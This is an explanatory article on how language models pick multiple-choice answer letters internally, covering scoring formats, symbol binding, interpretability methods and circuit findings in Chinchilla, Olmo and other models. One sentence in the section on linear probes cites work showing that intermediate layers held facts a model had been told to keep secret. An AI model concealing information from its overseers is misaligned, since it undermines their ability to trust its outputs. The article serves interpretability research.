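# How language models answer multiple-choice questions internally, and what this means for measured capability

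## What does a model have to do to answer a multiple-choice question?

Multiple-choice tests are a standard way to measure what a language model knows. The model receives a question with a fixed set of options, a program compares its choice with an answer key, and the share of correct choices is the score. The format is appealing largely because nobody has to grade prose. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a prominent example, MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Random guessing scores about 25%. Graduate students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources such as practice exams.

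Developers still publish such scores for their newest systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The page *GPQA Diamond* in the directory There's AI For That describes the benchmark as a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A table in OpenAI's announcement also lists models from Anthropic and Google, with scores between 92.6% and 95.3%. With gaps that small, a testing format that lowered one model's score by three points and left another's unchanged would change the ranking.

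### From prompt to score

Suppose the question is which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, and the options are oxygen, nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide. In the labelled format, the prompt contains the question, then the lines "A. oxygen", "B. nitrogen", "C. argon" and "D. carbon dioxide", and ends with "Answer:". The model processes this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments from its vocabulary. It then computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is a raw score for that token as the next one in the text. The evaluation program compares only the logits for A, B, C and D and records the option with the largest. If these logits are 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, it records "oxygen" and marks the model wrong.

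Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, write this rule as an argmax, in which the prediction is whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability given the prompt. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Over the four letters alone, it converts the invented logits to 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Softmax preserves the ranking, so logits and probabilities always give the same choice.

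The rule returns a letter even when the model would have written something else. If the token "The" had a logit of 7.0, the model would most likely begin a sentence, but the evaluator would still record A. Spacing also matters, because most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a common evaluation standard, therefore puts a space before each label in the list so that it is the same token as the label in the answer.

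Text scoring leaves the list out. The prompt holds only the question and "Answer:", and the evaluator computes how probable each option's words are as a continuation, one option at a time. For an option of several tokens this is the product of the token probabilities, or the sum of their logarithms. Here are invented values for the same model and the same question:

| Option | Logit of its label | Log-probability of its words | Log-probability per character |
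|---|---|---|---|
| A. oxygen | **3.0** | −2.1 | −0.35 |
| B. nitrogen | 2.0 | **−1.6** | −0.20 |
| C. argon | 1.0 | −4.5 | −0.90 |
| D. carbon dioxide | 0.0 | −2.7 | **−0.19** |

The model is right when scored by the probability of the answer's words, which is highest for nitrogen, but wrong when scored by its labels. The last column shows a weakness of text scoring. Long answers contain more tokens and so tend to have lower probabilities, and evaluators often correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens or characters. Here the correction goes too far, and carbon dioxide scores highest. Another correction compares the probability of the answer after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:", which discounts phrases that are common anyway. Gu and colleagues found no correction that suits every benchmark. They chose to divide by the number of characters for MMLU,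 and to compare with the bare prompt for ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions.

Scores can depend heavily on whether a model is scored on labels or text. Gu and colleagues collected the published ARC-Challenge results of several open models. On a leaderboard that used text scoring, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B were almost level, at 59.4% and 60.2%. In the labelled format, Meta's model card reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Small models trained only on next-token prediction often need text scoring to score above chance at all. For this reason, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open OLMo 2 models, scored most multiple-choice tasks in both formats and kept the better result. This is a sensible way to avoid underrating a weak model, but two scores in the same column may come from different formats.

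Some evaluations have models write out their reasoning before giving a letter. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) does this for one version of MMLU, then uses a program to extract the final letter from the text. Research on the network's internals has mostly examined models that give the letter as the next token after the prompt. Those findings may not apply to models that write out their reasoning first.

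### Symbol binding and the other steps

To answer a multiple-choice question with labelled options correctly, a model has to understand the question, judge the options, match its chosen option to the label, and output that label. These are requirements of the task, and a network may not carry them out in this order or as separate steps.

Each step can fail, and each failure produces a different pattern of errors. A model that misinterprets the atmosphere question as one about what people need to breathe will favour oxygen under both text and label scoring, wherever oxygen appears in the list. A model that interprets the question correctly but lacks the fact will spread its scores over several gases or favour a wrong one, again in both formats. If the model favours nitrogen but fails to connect it with B, text scoring gives the right answer, but the letter is no better than a guess. If the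 model makes that connection but also has a bias towards A, the bias can outweigh the connection, and the model then does well mainly on questions whose correct answer is A.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named the connecting step symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They argued that text scoring confuses how likely a phrase is as an answer with how likely it is as English. An unusual line from *Macbeth* may get a low probability even when it is the right answer. The labelled format avoids this, lets the model compare the options with one another, and needs only one pass through the network, while text scoring needs one or two per option. To test the argument, they randomly changed the capitalisation of the options in three benchmarks. The accuracy of Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code, fell by an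 average of 12.4 points with text scoring and 1.3 points with labels.

These advantages depend on the model's ability to bind. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Robinson and colleagues measured 57.4% for GPT-3 under the best variant of text scoring and 41.4% under labels. Codex did better with labels, scoring 83.0% compared with 65.6% by text. They suggest that training on code teaches binding because programs often refer to items by a key or an index. Code alone was not enough, since a version of the much smaller GPT-2 with the same kind of extra training stayed close to chance on their measure of binding.

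To compute that measure, Robinson and colleagues present each question with its options in every possible order, which makes 24 orders for four options, and take the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent answer. A person who thinks pizza is the answer will pick it wherever it appears, but GPT-3 chose A both when A was pizza and when A was French beans. A model that always outputs A gets 25%. A model that always picks the same content gets 100% even if that content is wrong, because the measure tests consistency rather than knowledge. It is less good at distinguishing poor binding from doubt, since a model that finds two options almost equally plausible may also switch between them when the order changes.

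To remove the need for knowledge, Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote prompts that contain a fact ("Corn is yellow"), a question about that fact, and four colours with letters. Every model in their study could produce the colour when the prompt listed no options, so a failure on the lettered version must come from the format. Comparing a model's score by answer text with its score by label gives a rougher indication of the same thing. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report that the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, reached 32% on MMLU by text and 26% by label.

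### The parts of a transformer

Researchers cannot tell from scores alone where a model failed between reading the question and giving the answer letter, so they look inside the network. All the models discussed here are transformers.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers depending on the size of the model. It keeps one such vector for every token position and passes it up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector as a "residual stream", because a layer does not replace it but adds its own output to it. After the last layer, the vector at any position is thus a plain sum:

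final hidden state = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The embedding is the vector the token started with. The other two terms correspond to the two parts of each layer. An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, takes the vector at one position, transforms it, and adds the result back at the same position. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix to form a query. It also multiplies the vector at each position up to and including the current one by two other matrices to form a key and a value. The dot product of the query and a key measures how well they match and determines how much weight that key's position receives. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

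The logits that determine the answer to the atmosphere question come from the last position, at the end of "Answer:". The model rescales the final hidden state there and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product with the row for "B" is the logit of B. The words "nitrogen" and "atmosphere" are at other positions, and only attention heads can move information about them to the last position. Many heads could do this, since Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 (32 layers of 32) and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 5,120 (80 layers of 64).

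### Four tools for looking inside

Because the final hidden state is a sum of outputs, each logit is also a sum of contributions if the rescaling at the end is treated as a fixed number. Direct logit attribution uses this to measure how much each component adds to each logit. Lieberum and colleagues multiply the output of a single head or MLP by the unembedding matrix and divide by the rescaling number, which gives the amount that component adds to A, B, C and D. They then subtract the average over the four letters, because raising all four equally does not change which one is highest. For example, a head that adds 2.2 to B and 0.2 to each other letter has an average of 0.7 and a net effect of 1.5 in favour of B.

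The method takes little compute, since one run of the model gives a score for every component. However, it measures only a component's direct effect on the output. An attention head that supplies a later head with the right information can be essential and still score close to zero.

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, applies the same unembedding matrix to the whole hidden state at an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there. If the letters score equally at layer 15 and B leads from layer 25 on, something in between has made B's lead visible to the projection. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may already hold the answer in a form that the matrix does not pick up, so the absence of a letter in early layers doesn't show that the answer is missing there. The letters that do appear can also be misleading. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from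 Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens until the very end of the network in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and that it works poorly on models such as BLOOM. That paper proposes the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer. Neither version changes anything in the network, so neither can establish that a hidden state causes the output.

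Activation patching intervenes in the model's computation. Researchers run the model on the atmosphere question twice, once with nitrogen at B and once with the options reordered so that nitrogen is at D. The model has to answer both correctly. They then repeat the first run, but at a chosen layer they replace the hidden state at the last position with the one saved from the second run. If the output changes from B to D, that hidden state carried the information that determined the letter. If it stays at B, either that information had not yet reached the last position or later layers overrode it. Researchers repeat this for every layer, and for individual heads and MLPs, to find where the replacement changes the answer.

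Patching results depend on how the two prompts differ. If only the order of the options differs, patching can locate where the model chooses the answer letter, but not the knowledge that air is mostly nitrogen, because both runs contain that knowledge. Replacing one component at a time can also miss a mechanism in which a second head takes over when the first is changed. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that such backups explain some of their more confusing results. They add that mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects of its own.

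A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at some layer and position, and label it with the correct option. Training then finds a set of weights for each option so that the weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state is highest for the correct option. If the probe also succeeds on questions left out of training, a linear rule can recover the correct answer from the hidden states.

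The probe does not show that the model uses this information. Later layers may not use the direction that the probe found, and the probe's weights were fitted using an answer key that the model did not have. There is good evidence that internal states can hold more information than the output reveals. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which projections of intermediate layers contained facts that the model had been told to keep secret. Testing whether a direction matters for the answer requires changing the hidden state along that direction and checking whether the letter changes.

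## How does Chinchilla turn a chosen answer into a letter?

Early research on the internal mechanisms of language models used very small models, such as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In July 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tried the same methods on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They chose multiple-choice questions because part of the task, matching the chosen option to its letter, is mechanical. They studied only this part, not how the model retrieves the facts it needs.

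They based their view that the mechanical part is hard on tests of three sizes of Chinchilla. They scored each model on MMLU both by the label and by the text of the right option, with five worked examples at the start of each prompt.

| Model size | Accuracy by label | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

When scored by label, the 7B model does hardly better than random guessing. When scored by text, it is 7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so it has a little knowledge that label scoring misses. The 70B model leads it by 42 points on labels and 33 on text, so switching to text closes only 9 points of the gap. Most of the remaining 33 points probably reflect knowledge that the smaller model lacks, although text scoring may also miss some of what it knows.

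The researchers wrote a synthetic task to test whether models can match an answer to its letter when no factual knowledge is needed. Each question asks which of four options corresponds to a given word or word fragment, and one option is an exact copy of it. Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models' loss (the average negative log probability they gave the correct letter) matched that of a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25%. The smaller models had therefore learned that the next token should be A, B, C or D, but could not identify the correct one.

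This failure does not mean that a model needs 70 billion parameters to use answer letters. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appeared late in Chinchilla because multiple-choice questions are rare in its training data, not because the task is hard to learn. A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, supports this by reporting that Llama 3.2 3B scored above 90% on a very similar word-matching task.

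### Which components raise the right letter

For the internal analysis, the researchers used only the 70B model and gave it no worked examples. Each prompt names a subject, asks a question, lists four options marked (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (". The open bracket keeps the model from dividing its probability among the different tokens for the same letter. The researchers took the questions from six MMLU subjects on which Chinchilla does particularly well, because they assumed the circuit, the set of components that produce the behaviour, would be easier to find there.

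They then used direct logit attribution to measure the direct effect of every attention head and every MLP on the four letters. In symbols, for a component with output *f*(*p*) at the last position of a prompt *p*:

Δ(*p*) = W_ABCD · *f*(*p*) / RMS(*p*)

Δ_net(*p*) = Δ(*p*) − average of Δ(*p*) over A, B, C and D

W_ABCD contains the four rows of the unembedding matrix for the answer letters. RMS(*p*) is the rescaling number, which in Chinchilla is the root mean square of the numbers in the final hidden state. The researchers averaged the net effect on the correct letter over 128 prompts.

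Subtracting the average hides any component that raises all four answer letters equally, because its net effect becomes zero. Such components can still matter, since a model has to raise the answer letters above all other tokens before it can prefer B to A. Lieberum and colleagues found several of them but did not study them further, because they wanted to know how the model picks one letter over the others.

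In Chinchilla, 45 of the 5,200 heads and MLPs (32 heads and 13 MLPs) account for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Most of the 13 MLPs are specialised, so one may contribute strongly when the answer is a particular letter but do nothing or even harm when it is another. The model therefore succeeds across all four letters partly by adding up components that each work for only one or two.

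A component can have a large direct effect without the answer depending on it, because later layers can cancel the effect. The researchers therefore patched all 45 components at once, replacing their outputs with those from a second prompt that had a different correct letter. The patch recovered most of the model's loss and accuracy on the second prompt.

The 45 components are enough to pass the choice on to the output, but they may not be the whole circuit. Any earlier component that helped determine the choice has already influenced the outputs of these 45, so the patch works without including it. Lieberum and colleagues say this kind of test finds a cross-section of the circuit, and they had to look for the earlier parts separately.

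Patching the components one at a time gave less orderly results. The two with the largest direct effects changed the answer much less than those effects suggested. Head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) changed it far more. The effect of a single component also varied widely across 1,024 prompts. L30 H26 had a median effect of zero but did have an effect on some of them. When the correct answer was B, almost every component had a negative effect, and the researchers could not explain why. They did not use these results to shorten their list of components, so it may include some whose contributions later layers cancel.

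One possible explanation is backup behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that when researchers disabled a whole attention layer, another compensated. The researchers also found that late MLPs lower the score of the leading token, which would fit Lieberum and colleagues' guess that the last part of Chinchilla may weaken logits that are too strong. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single heads in models of several families and sizes and again found compensation, but it was incomplete, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overshot. Some of it came from a change in the rescaling of the final hidden state, which the direct-effect formula treats as fixed. The joint patch of all 45 components is better evidence than any of the individual scores because it leaves fewer components free to compensate.

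### From the option's text to its label

To find out what the 32 heads do, the researchers looked at where each one attends from the last position. They multiplied the attention on each position by the length of the value vector there, because a head gets almost nothing from a position with a tiny value vector, even if it puts most of its attention there. The heads fell into four groups, with no sharp boundaries between them.

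| Group of heads | Where they attend | Probable role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | The label of the correct option | Copy that letter to the output |
| Uniform | All four labels about equally | Unknown |
| Single-letter | Mostly one fixed label | Unknown; may work only in combination |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt | Strengthen information that is already there |

The single-letter heads are puzzling because a head that always attends to the label B seems to behave the same whether or not B is correct, and the hidden state at B generally cannot show which option is right. D is a partial exception, because the model has already processed the other three options when it reaches that label and might rule them all out. Several single-letter heads could still combine to form a useful rule, but Lieberum and colleagues did not test this.

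The correct letter heads are the ones that could work for any question. One of them, L40 H62, has the largest direct effect of all the components. In the question about the main gas in the atmosphere, where nitrogen is option B, a correct letter head attends from the last position to the label B and raises the logit of B. It must first receive the information that B is the label to attend to.

The researchers traced this information with path patching, which changes one connection between two components and leaves the others unchanged. They subtracted one component's output from the input to a correct letter head, added the same component's output from a prompt with a different answer, and recorded whether the head's attention moved to the other prompt's correct letter. They changed the input only at the last position, so any movement had to come from a change in the query.

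L24 H18 had the strongest and most consistent influence. Like L19 H51 and L26 H20, it attends from the last position to the final tokens of the correct option's text. The researchers call these three heads content gatherers. In the atmosphere question, L24 H18 attends to the end of "nitrogen" and adds information from it to the hidden state at the last position. Sixteen layers later, L40 H62 forms its query from that hidden state, and the query matches the key at label B. This explains why L24 H18 adds little to the letter logits directly but has a large effect through the heads that do.

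Content gatherers sometimes divide their attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. Three other heads, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, also influence the queries but attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt. The researchers speculate that these heads may clean up or strengthen what the content gatherers have put there. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes content gatherers in a different task, naming the colour of an object, where they also influence the queries of later heads that copy the answer.

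For a correct letter head to produce the letter B, it must attend to the label B, and the hidden state there must hold the letter's identity in a form that the head can copy. Lieberum and colleagues calculated what each correct letter head would add to the logits if all its attention fell on a single label, and repeated this for hidden states from successive layers. The effect grew steadily with depth, mostly because of MLPs after layer 15, which the researchers call symbol binding MLPs. These MLPs make the letter at each label easier to copy, and act in the same way whichever option is correct. They do not connect nitrogen with B, as their name might suggest. Their contributions also differ from one correct letter head to another, so the heads do not all take the letter's identity from the same part of the hidden state.

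### Why the heads attend to labels

A simpler design would need no separate content gatherers. Each label comes just before its option's text, so an earlier attention head could copy the letter B forward to "nitrogen". A head at the last position could then find the right text and copy the letter stored there. The researchers note that one might have expected this design because it resembles induction, a familiar mechanism by which models continue a repeated sequence. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

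Chinchilla's attention patterns are evidence against this design. Of the heads with large direct effects, only L24 H18 and L28 H23 take much information from positions outside the introductory sentence, the labels and the end of the prompt. The heads that copy the letter attend to the labels. Causal masking lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The label B comes before "nitrogen", so the hidden state at B cannot contain anything about that option's text. The information that nitrogen is correct has to reach the last position by another route, and the content gatherers provide one.

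Masking would allow the simpler design, since information about each letter can move forward from the label to the option's text. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found something close to this design in four families of open-weight models, where certain heads attend to the end of an option's text and copy the option's identity from there.

A head could also find the right label without any content gatherer. The label C contains nothing about its own option, but it can contain information about options A and B. Lieberum and colleagues describe a rule that uses this information. It excludes every label after the correct option and, among the rest, favours the one with the most wrong options before it. If nitrogen is at B, the rule excludes C and D, then selects B because one wrong option precedes B and none precedes A. If the right answer is at D, the rule selects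 D because three wrong options precede it, more than for any other label. The researchers think that L30 H45 may use some version of this rule. To see whether the correct letter heads do too, they had to break the heads' queries and keys into components.

### What the queries and keys encode

For each correct letter head, the researchers collected the query at the last position and the keys at the four labels from 1,024 prompts. They split each vector into its average over all the prompts and a remainder specific to the prompt or label. If q̄ and k̄ are the averages and q′ and k′ the remainders, the dot product of query and key has four terms:

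q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they cannot favour any one of them. The third term could favour the correct label if the key there contained a mark of correctness that a fixed query could match. In Chinchilla, only the fourth term contained significant information about the right letter. The correct letter heads therefore need a query that changes with the answer, which is evidence that they do not find the correct label from the keys alone.

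To find out how much of these vectors the heads need, the researchers used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each correct letter head, three directions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variation in the queries and keys. When they discarded everything else, the heads' direct effects stayed about the same. They also patched in attention patterns calculated from the reduced vectors, and these worked as well as patterns from the full ones.

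A choice among four labels should take three dimensions, since four equidistant points form a tetrahedron. The keys of L40 H62 have this shape, with a cluster for each letter at the corners. When the answer is B, the queries point in the same direction as the keys at the label B, and the same holds for the other letters. The queries are more scattered than the keys, which the researchers suggest reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. The letters are not perfectly separated, since in every correct letter head the average directions for at least two of them overlap significantly.

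With ordinary labels, B is always the second item, so the key at B could mean either "second item in the list" or "the item with the letter B". Lieberum and colleagues started from the hypothesis that these directions encode an item's place in the list, and tested it by changing the labels in the prompts. If the hypothesis is right, directions found with A, B, C and D should still work when the labels are O, E, B and P, where B is the third item.

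With random capital letters as the option labels, attention calculated from the three directions recovered only between a third and a half of the loss. So some of what the heads match on carries over to other letters, but the rest is specific to A, B, C and D. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons, and removing the opening sentence about a knowledgeable AI, had no significant effect.

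The failure was clearer with the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Chinchilla did the task poorly even without any intervention, and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute at all. An informal check suggested that the values at the number labels were intact but received almost no attention, so the problem seemed to be in matching the query to the labels rather than in copying them. Chinchilla's tokenizer turns a number in brackets into a single token, so the researchers also had to change the punctuation and the closing words, which makes the comparison with letters less exact.

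The lengths of the query and key remainders help to explain these results. With random letters, the remainders mostly pointed in the same directions as before but were shorter, and with numbers they were shorter still. Shorter vectors produce a weaker preference for the matching label. For example, if that label's dot product exceeded each of the other three by 4 (an invented number), the softmax would give it about 95% of the attention that the labels receive. Halving the length of both the query and key remainders would reduce the advantage to 1 and the share to about 48%. The head would still attend most to the matching label, but it would copy much more of the others.

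The researchers could not determine why the vectors shrink. The directions may encode the letters as well as their place in the list. Alternatively, the model may track only the place, but less reliably for lists labelled O, E, B and P because such lists were rare in training. The researchers did find evidence against a third possibility, that the heads match token positions such as "the 110th token". Patching attention between prompts of different lengths still worked, even though the labels were at different positions.

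### The algorithm in words

Lieberum and colleagues wrote the operation of a correct letter head as a short program, which runs at the last position of the prompt:

1. Get the item number at each position in the prompt. These are the keys.
2. Get the number of the correct item from the hidden state at the last position. This is the query.
3. Find the position whose item number best matches the number of the correct item.
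4. Get the identity of the token at that position. This is the value.
5. Raise the logit of that token.

For the atmosphere question, the query stands for the second item and best matches the label B, so the head raises the logit of B. The program is the ordinary attention calculation with names for the query, keys and values, so its usefulness depends on how accurate those names are. The experiments with random letters and numbers contradict the name "item number", which implies that any four labels would work. The program also gives no reliable prediction for a list labelled 1, 2, C and D. The researchers concluded that such descriptions are useful for an overview of a circuit, but that a detailed analysis has to use the vectors and matrices themselves.

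Nanda, a co-author who summarised the work for the team, wrote that the standard methods still worked at this size, but finding the circuit took many months of manual effort. He described the match with "nth item in the list" as "pretty messy". He guessed that models of every size are similarly messy, in which case researchers could study the problem faster in small ones.

The evidence for the circuit is good for the correct letter heads, whose attention, direct effects and response to patching are consistent with one another. It is weaker for the amplification heads, whose role the researchers inferred from their late position in the network and from where they attend. The researchers present the full path from the option's text to the output as a hypothesis, with some connections unproven.

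Another limitation is that the researchers chose six subjects on which Chinchilla does well, which leaves open what happens when the model is unsure or wrong. They found largely the same components at work in the synthetic word-matching task, which suggests that the circuit is not specific to those subjects. They did not examine what the heads do in ordinary text, but *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) did so for a head that selects answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. None of the passages that activated this head most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The paper's best description is that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention, and that answer selection is one instance of this.

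The largest gap is at the start of the path, where Lieberum and colleagues do not know how a content gatherer comes to attend to nitrogen and not to oxygen. They speculate that it compares a compressed form of the question, held in its query, with a summary of each option stored at the end of that option's text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) instead found that a "correct answer" signal at the tokens of the right option draws attention to it, as they report in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Such a signal cannot fully explain the choice when the options come before the question, because the model then processes the options without access to the question. According to *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, Llama 3 models use almost the same heads for the final step in either order.

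## Do other models produce the letter in the same way?

Chinchilla is a single closed model, so other models might not share its circuit. Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching and vocabulary projection to look for the same steps in three families of open-weight models. They tested several models from each family, then studied the one in each that did best on lettered questions. These were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. "Instruct" means the model was trained further to follow instructions. The largest of the three has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters.

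### Telling a format failure from missing knowledge

The researchers used 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the best continuation of a sentence. Their third task, Colors, has 105 test questions. Each prompt states the answer before asking for its letter, and the three wrong options are other colours drawn at random from a set of ten. In the main experiments, every prompt began with three worked examples.

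They presented each question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, and averaged the results. They repeated this with the labels Q, Z, R, X and again with 1, 2, 3, 4, which makes 12 prompts per question. When they compared models, they reported the lowest of the three averages, so a model had to do well with all three sets of labels to get a high score.

Suppose two models both score 30% on MMLU, but one scores 98% on Colors and the other 27%. The model with 98% can match options to letters, so its low MMLU score is probably due to the difficulty of the questions. The other model's MMLU score is very weak evidence about its knowledge, because it would fail even on questions whose answers it knew. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that many of the models they tested had perfect or nearly perfect scores on Colors but much lower ones on HellaSwag and MMLU. They attribute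 these models' errors to the difficulty of the questions.

But Colors is an easy test of symbol binding, because the right option repeats a word from the prompt and every option is a common colour word. A model could pass it and still mix up labels when the options are long or almost equally plausible. The final version of Olmo's base model (the one without instruction training) separates the four letters widely on Colors. On the harder tasks, the gap between the letters is smaller and varies more, even when the model is right. Either doubt about the answer or weaker binding could explain this, and the Colors score doesn't show which.

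### One layer and one head in Olmo

Olmo 7B Instruct has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one from another prompt, one layer at a time. Patching below layer 24 did not change the predicted letter, but patching at layer 24 or later made the model give the other prompt's letter. Results on HellaSwag were similar, except that patching layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect.

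They then replaced only the attention output or only the MLP output of each layer. Most of the effect came from attention at layer 24. When they tested the heads one by one on part of HellaSwag, a single head was responsible for it. This head delivers the information that determines the letter, but it may not be what computes which option is right. The hidden states at the options' tokens may already contain that information, and replacing an output at the last position doesn't change them.

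Vocabulary projection shows the letter at a later layer than patching does. The largest increases in the predicted letter's logit come at layers 26 and 29, so for at least one layer the hidden state determines the answer but projection doesn't show it clearly.

In Olmo, both attention and the MLP at layer 29 raise the letters' logits, but the MLP raises all four by about the same amount. Attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 puts one letter ahead of the others. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer add a noticeable amount to any letter, and some of these do so only for particular letters. Chinchilla also relies on few heads, but several of its MLPs raise one letter more than another. This difference between the models may be real, or it may come from the measurements, since Lieberum and colleagues scored each MLP letter by letter and the Olmo result is an average.

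The important layers in each model were largely the same for all three tasks, although accuracy differed a great deal. This agrees with the finding that Chinchilla uses largely the same components for MMLU and for matching words, and suggests that the final steps do not depend on how hard the question is. But patching required the model to answer correctly in both orders, so the experiments do not show what happens when it is wrong.

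Worked examples mostly affect the end of the process. Olmo's accuracy was similar without them, but the predicted letter did not get almost all the probability. When the prompt included examples, layers 29 to 31 raised that letter far above every other token in the vocabulary. An evaluator who compares only the logits of the four answer letters would hardly notice the difference, but one who lets the model write freely might get something other than a letter.

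### Unfamiliar labels

With the labels Q, Z, R and X, vocabulary projection shows that Olmo and Qwen first assign some probability to A, B, C and D, which are not labels in the prompt. The models then switch abruptly to the right symbols, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23 of its 28. Another random set, O, E, B and P, gives the same pattern. Wiegreffe and colleagues do not report this pattern for Llama.

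Projection can mislead, but patching identifies the same layer in Olmo. A hidden state from a Q/Z/R/X prompt clearly raises the new letter's score only from layer 29 on, five layers later than with ordinary labels. The researchers suggest that layer 24 may carry the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If so, projection could decode "second option" as B until the model retrieves the label Z.

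The late switch leaves few layers for further processing, which could explain why some models do badly with unusual labels. Most of the models tested still handled all three label sets on Colors. When the labels were numbers, Olmo made no such switch, and the probability of A, B, C and D stayed negligible throughout. Chinchilla, by contrast, did poorly with 1, 2, 3 and 4. The comparison is not quite fair, because Chinchilla saw no worked examples, while the open models saw three with the same labels as the question.

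### When a model learns the format

Olmo's developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, so the researchers could find out when the base model learned to answer with letters. Its accuracy on Colors rose from nearly random to nearly 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of about 652,000, or roughly 12% to 15% of the way through training. Some checkpoints that did well on Colors still did poorly on HellaSwag and MMLU.

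This makes early scores in the labelled format hard to interpret. If a developer compares two training mixtures at 60,000 steps, both models may score about 25% on MMLU even if one has learned much more. If one mixture leads its model to learn the format sooner, that model will look more knowledgeable at 90,000 steps for that reason alone. Within a single run, a jump from 25% to 35% between 60,000 and 120,000 steps could come from new knowledge, the format, or both. Text scoring avoids the problem because it doesn't use letters, and a quick test on Colors would show whether labelled scores are meaningful yet.

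The ability is also weak at first. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the model ranks the right letter first on most Colors questions, but by a small margin. It assigns most of the probability to that letter only after much more training. Until then, a slight bias toward one letter could reverse the ranking on a harder question.

These step counts come from one training run of one model. If the turning point depends on the training data, as Lieberum and colleagues suspected for Chinchilla, developers would have to measure it for each run.

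### Heads that attend to the ends of the options

Neither patching nor projection shows where Olmo's important head attends. Sun and colleagues examined this in other models while studying why a model that answers a question correctly switches to a wrong answer when the prompt argues for that answer. They used instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B.

The main test has 489 factual questions with four options each. For each question, nine short passages argue for the same wrong option. Three appeal to logic, three to credibility and three to emotion. A control prompt has a neutral sentence instead of a passage. The models answered between 48% and 66% of the control prompts correctly. The passages turned 34% of Gemma's correct answers and 63% of OLMo's into wrong ones.

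Sun and colleagues took cases in which a persuasive passage had switched the model's answer to the option the passage promoted. They reran the persuasive prompt, replacing one head's output at the last position with its output from the control prompt, and measured how far the probability of the correct option recovered. In each model, one or two heads stood out, which they call decision heads.

| Model | Decision head | Recovery from replacing its output | Recovery from replacing only its attention |
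|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | L17 H24 | 47 points | 42 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | L29 H11 | 66 points | 57 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | L18 H19 | 36 points | 27 points |
| Qwen3 4B | L24 H31 | 36 points | 28 points |
| Qwen3 4B | L24 H29 | 28 points | 20 points |

In Llama, the next best head recovered only 12 points. Replacing both Qwen heads at once recovered 80 points, more than the sum of their separate effects (64 points). Each head may partly make up for the other when only one is changed, although changes in probability do not add up exactly anyway.

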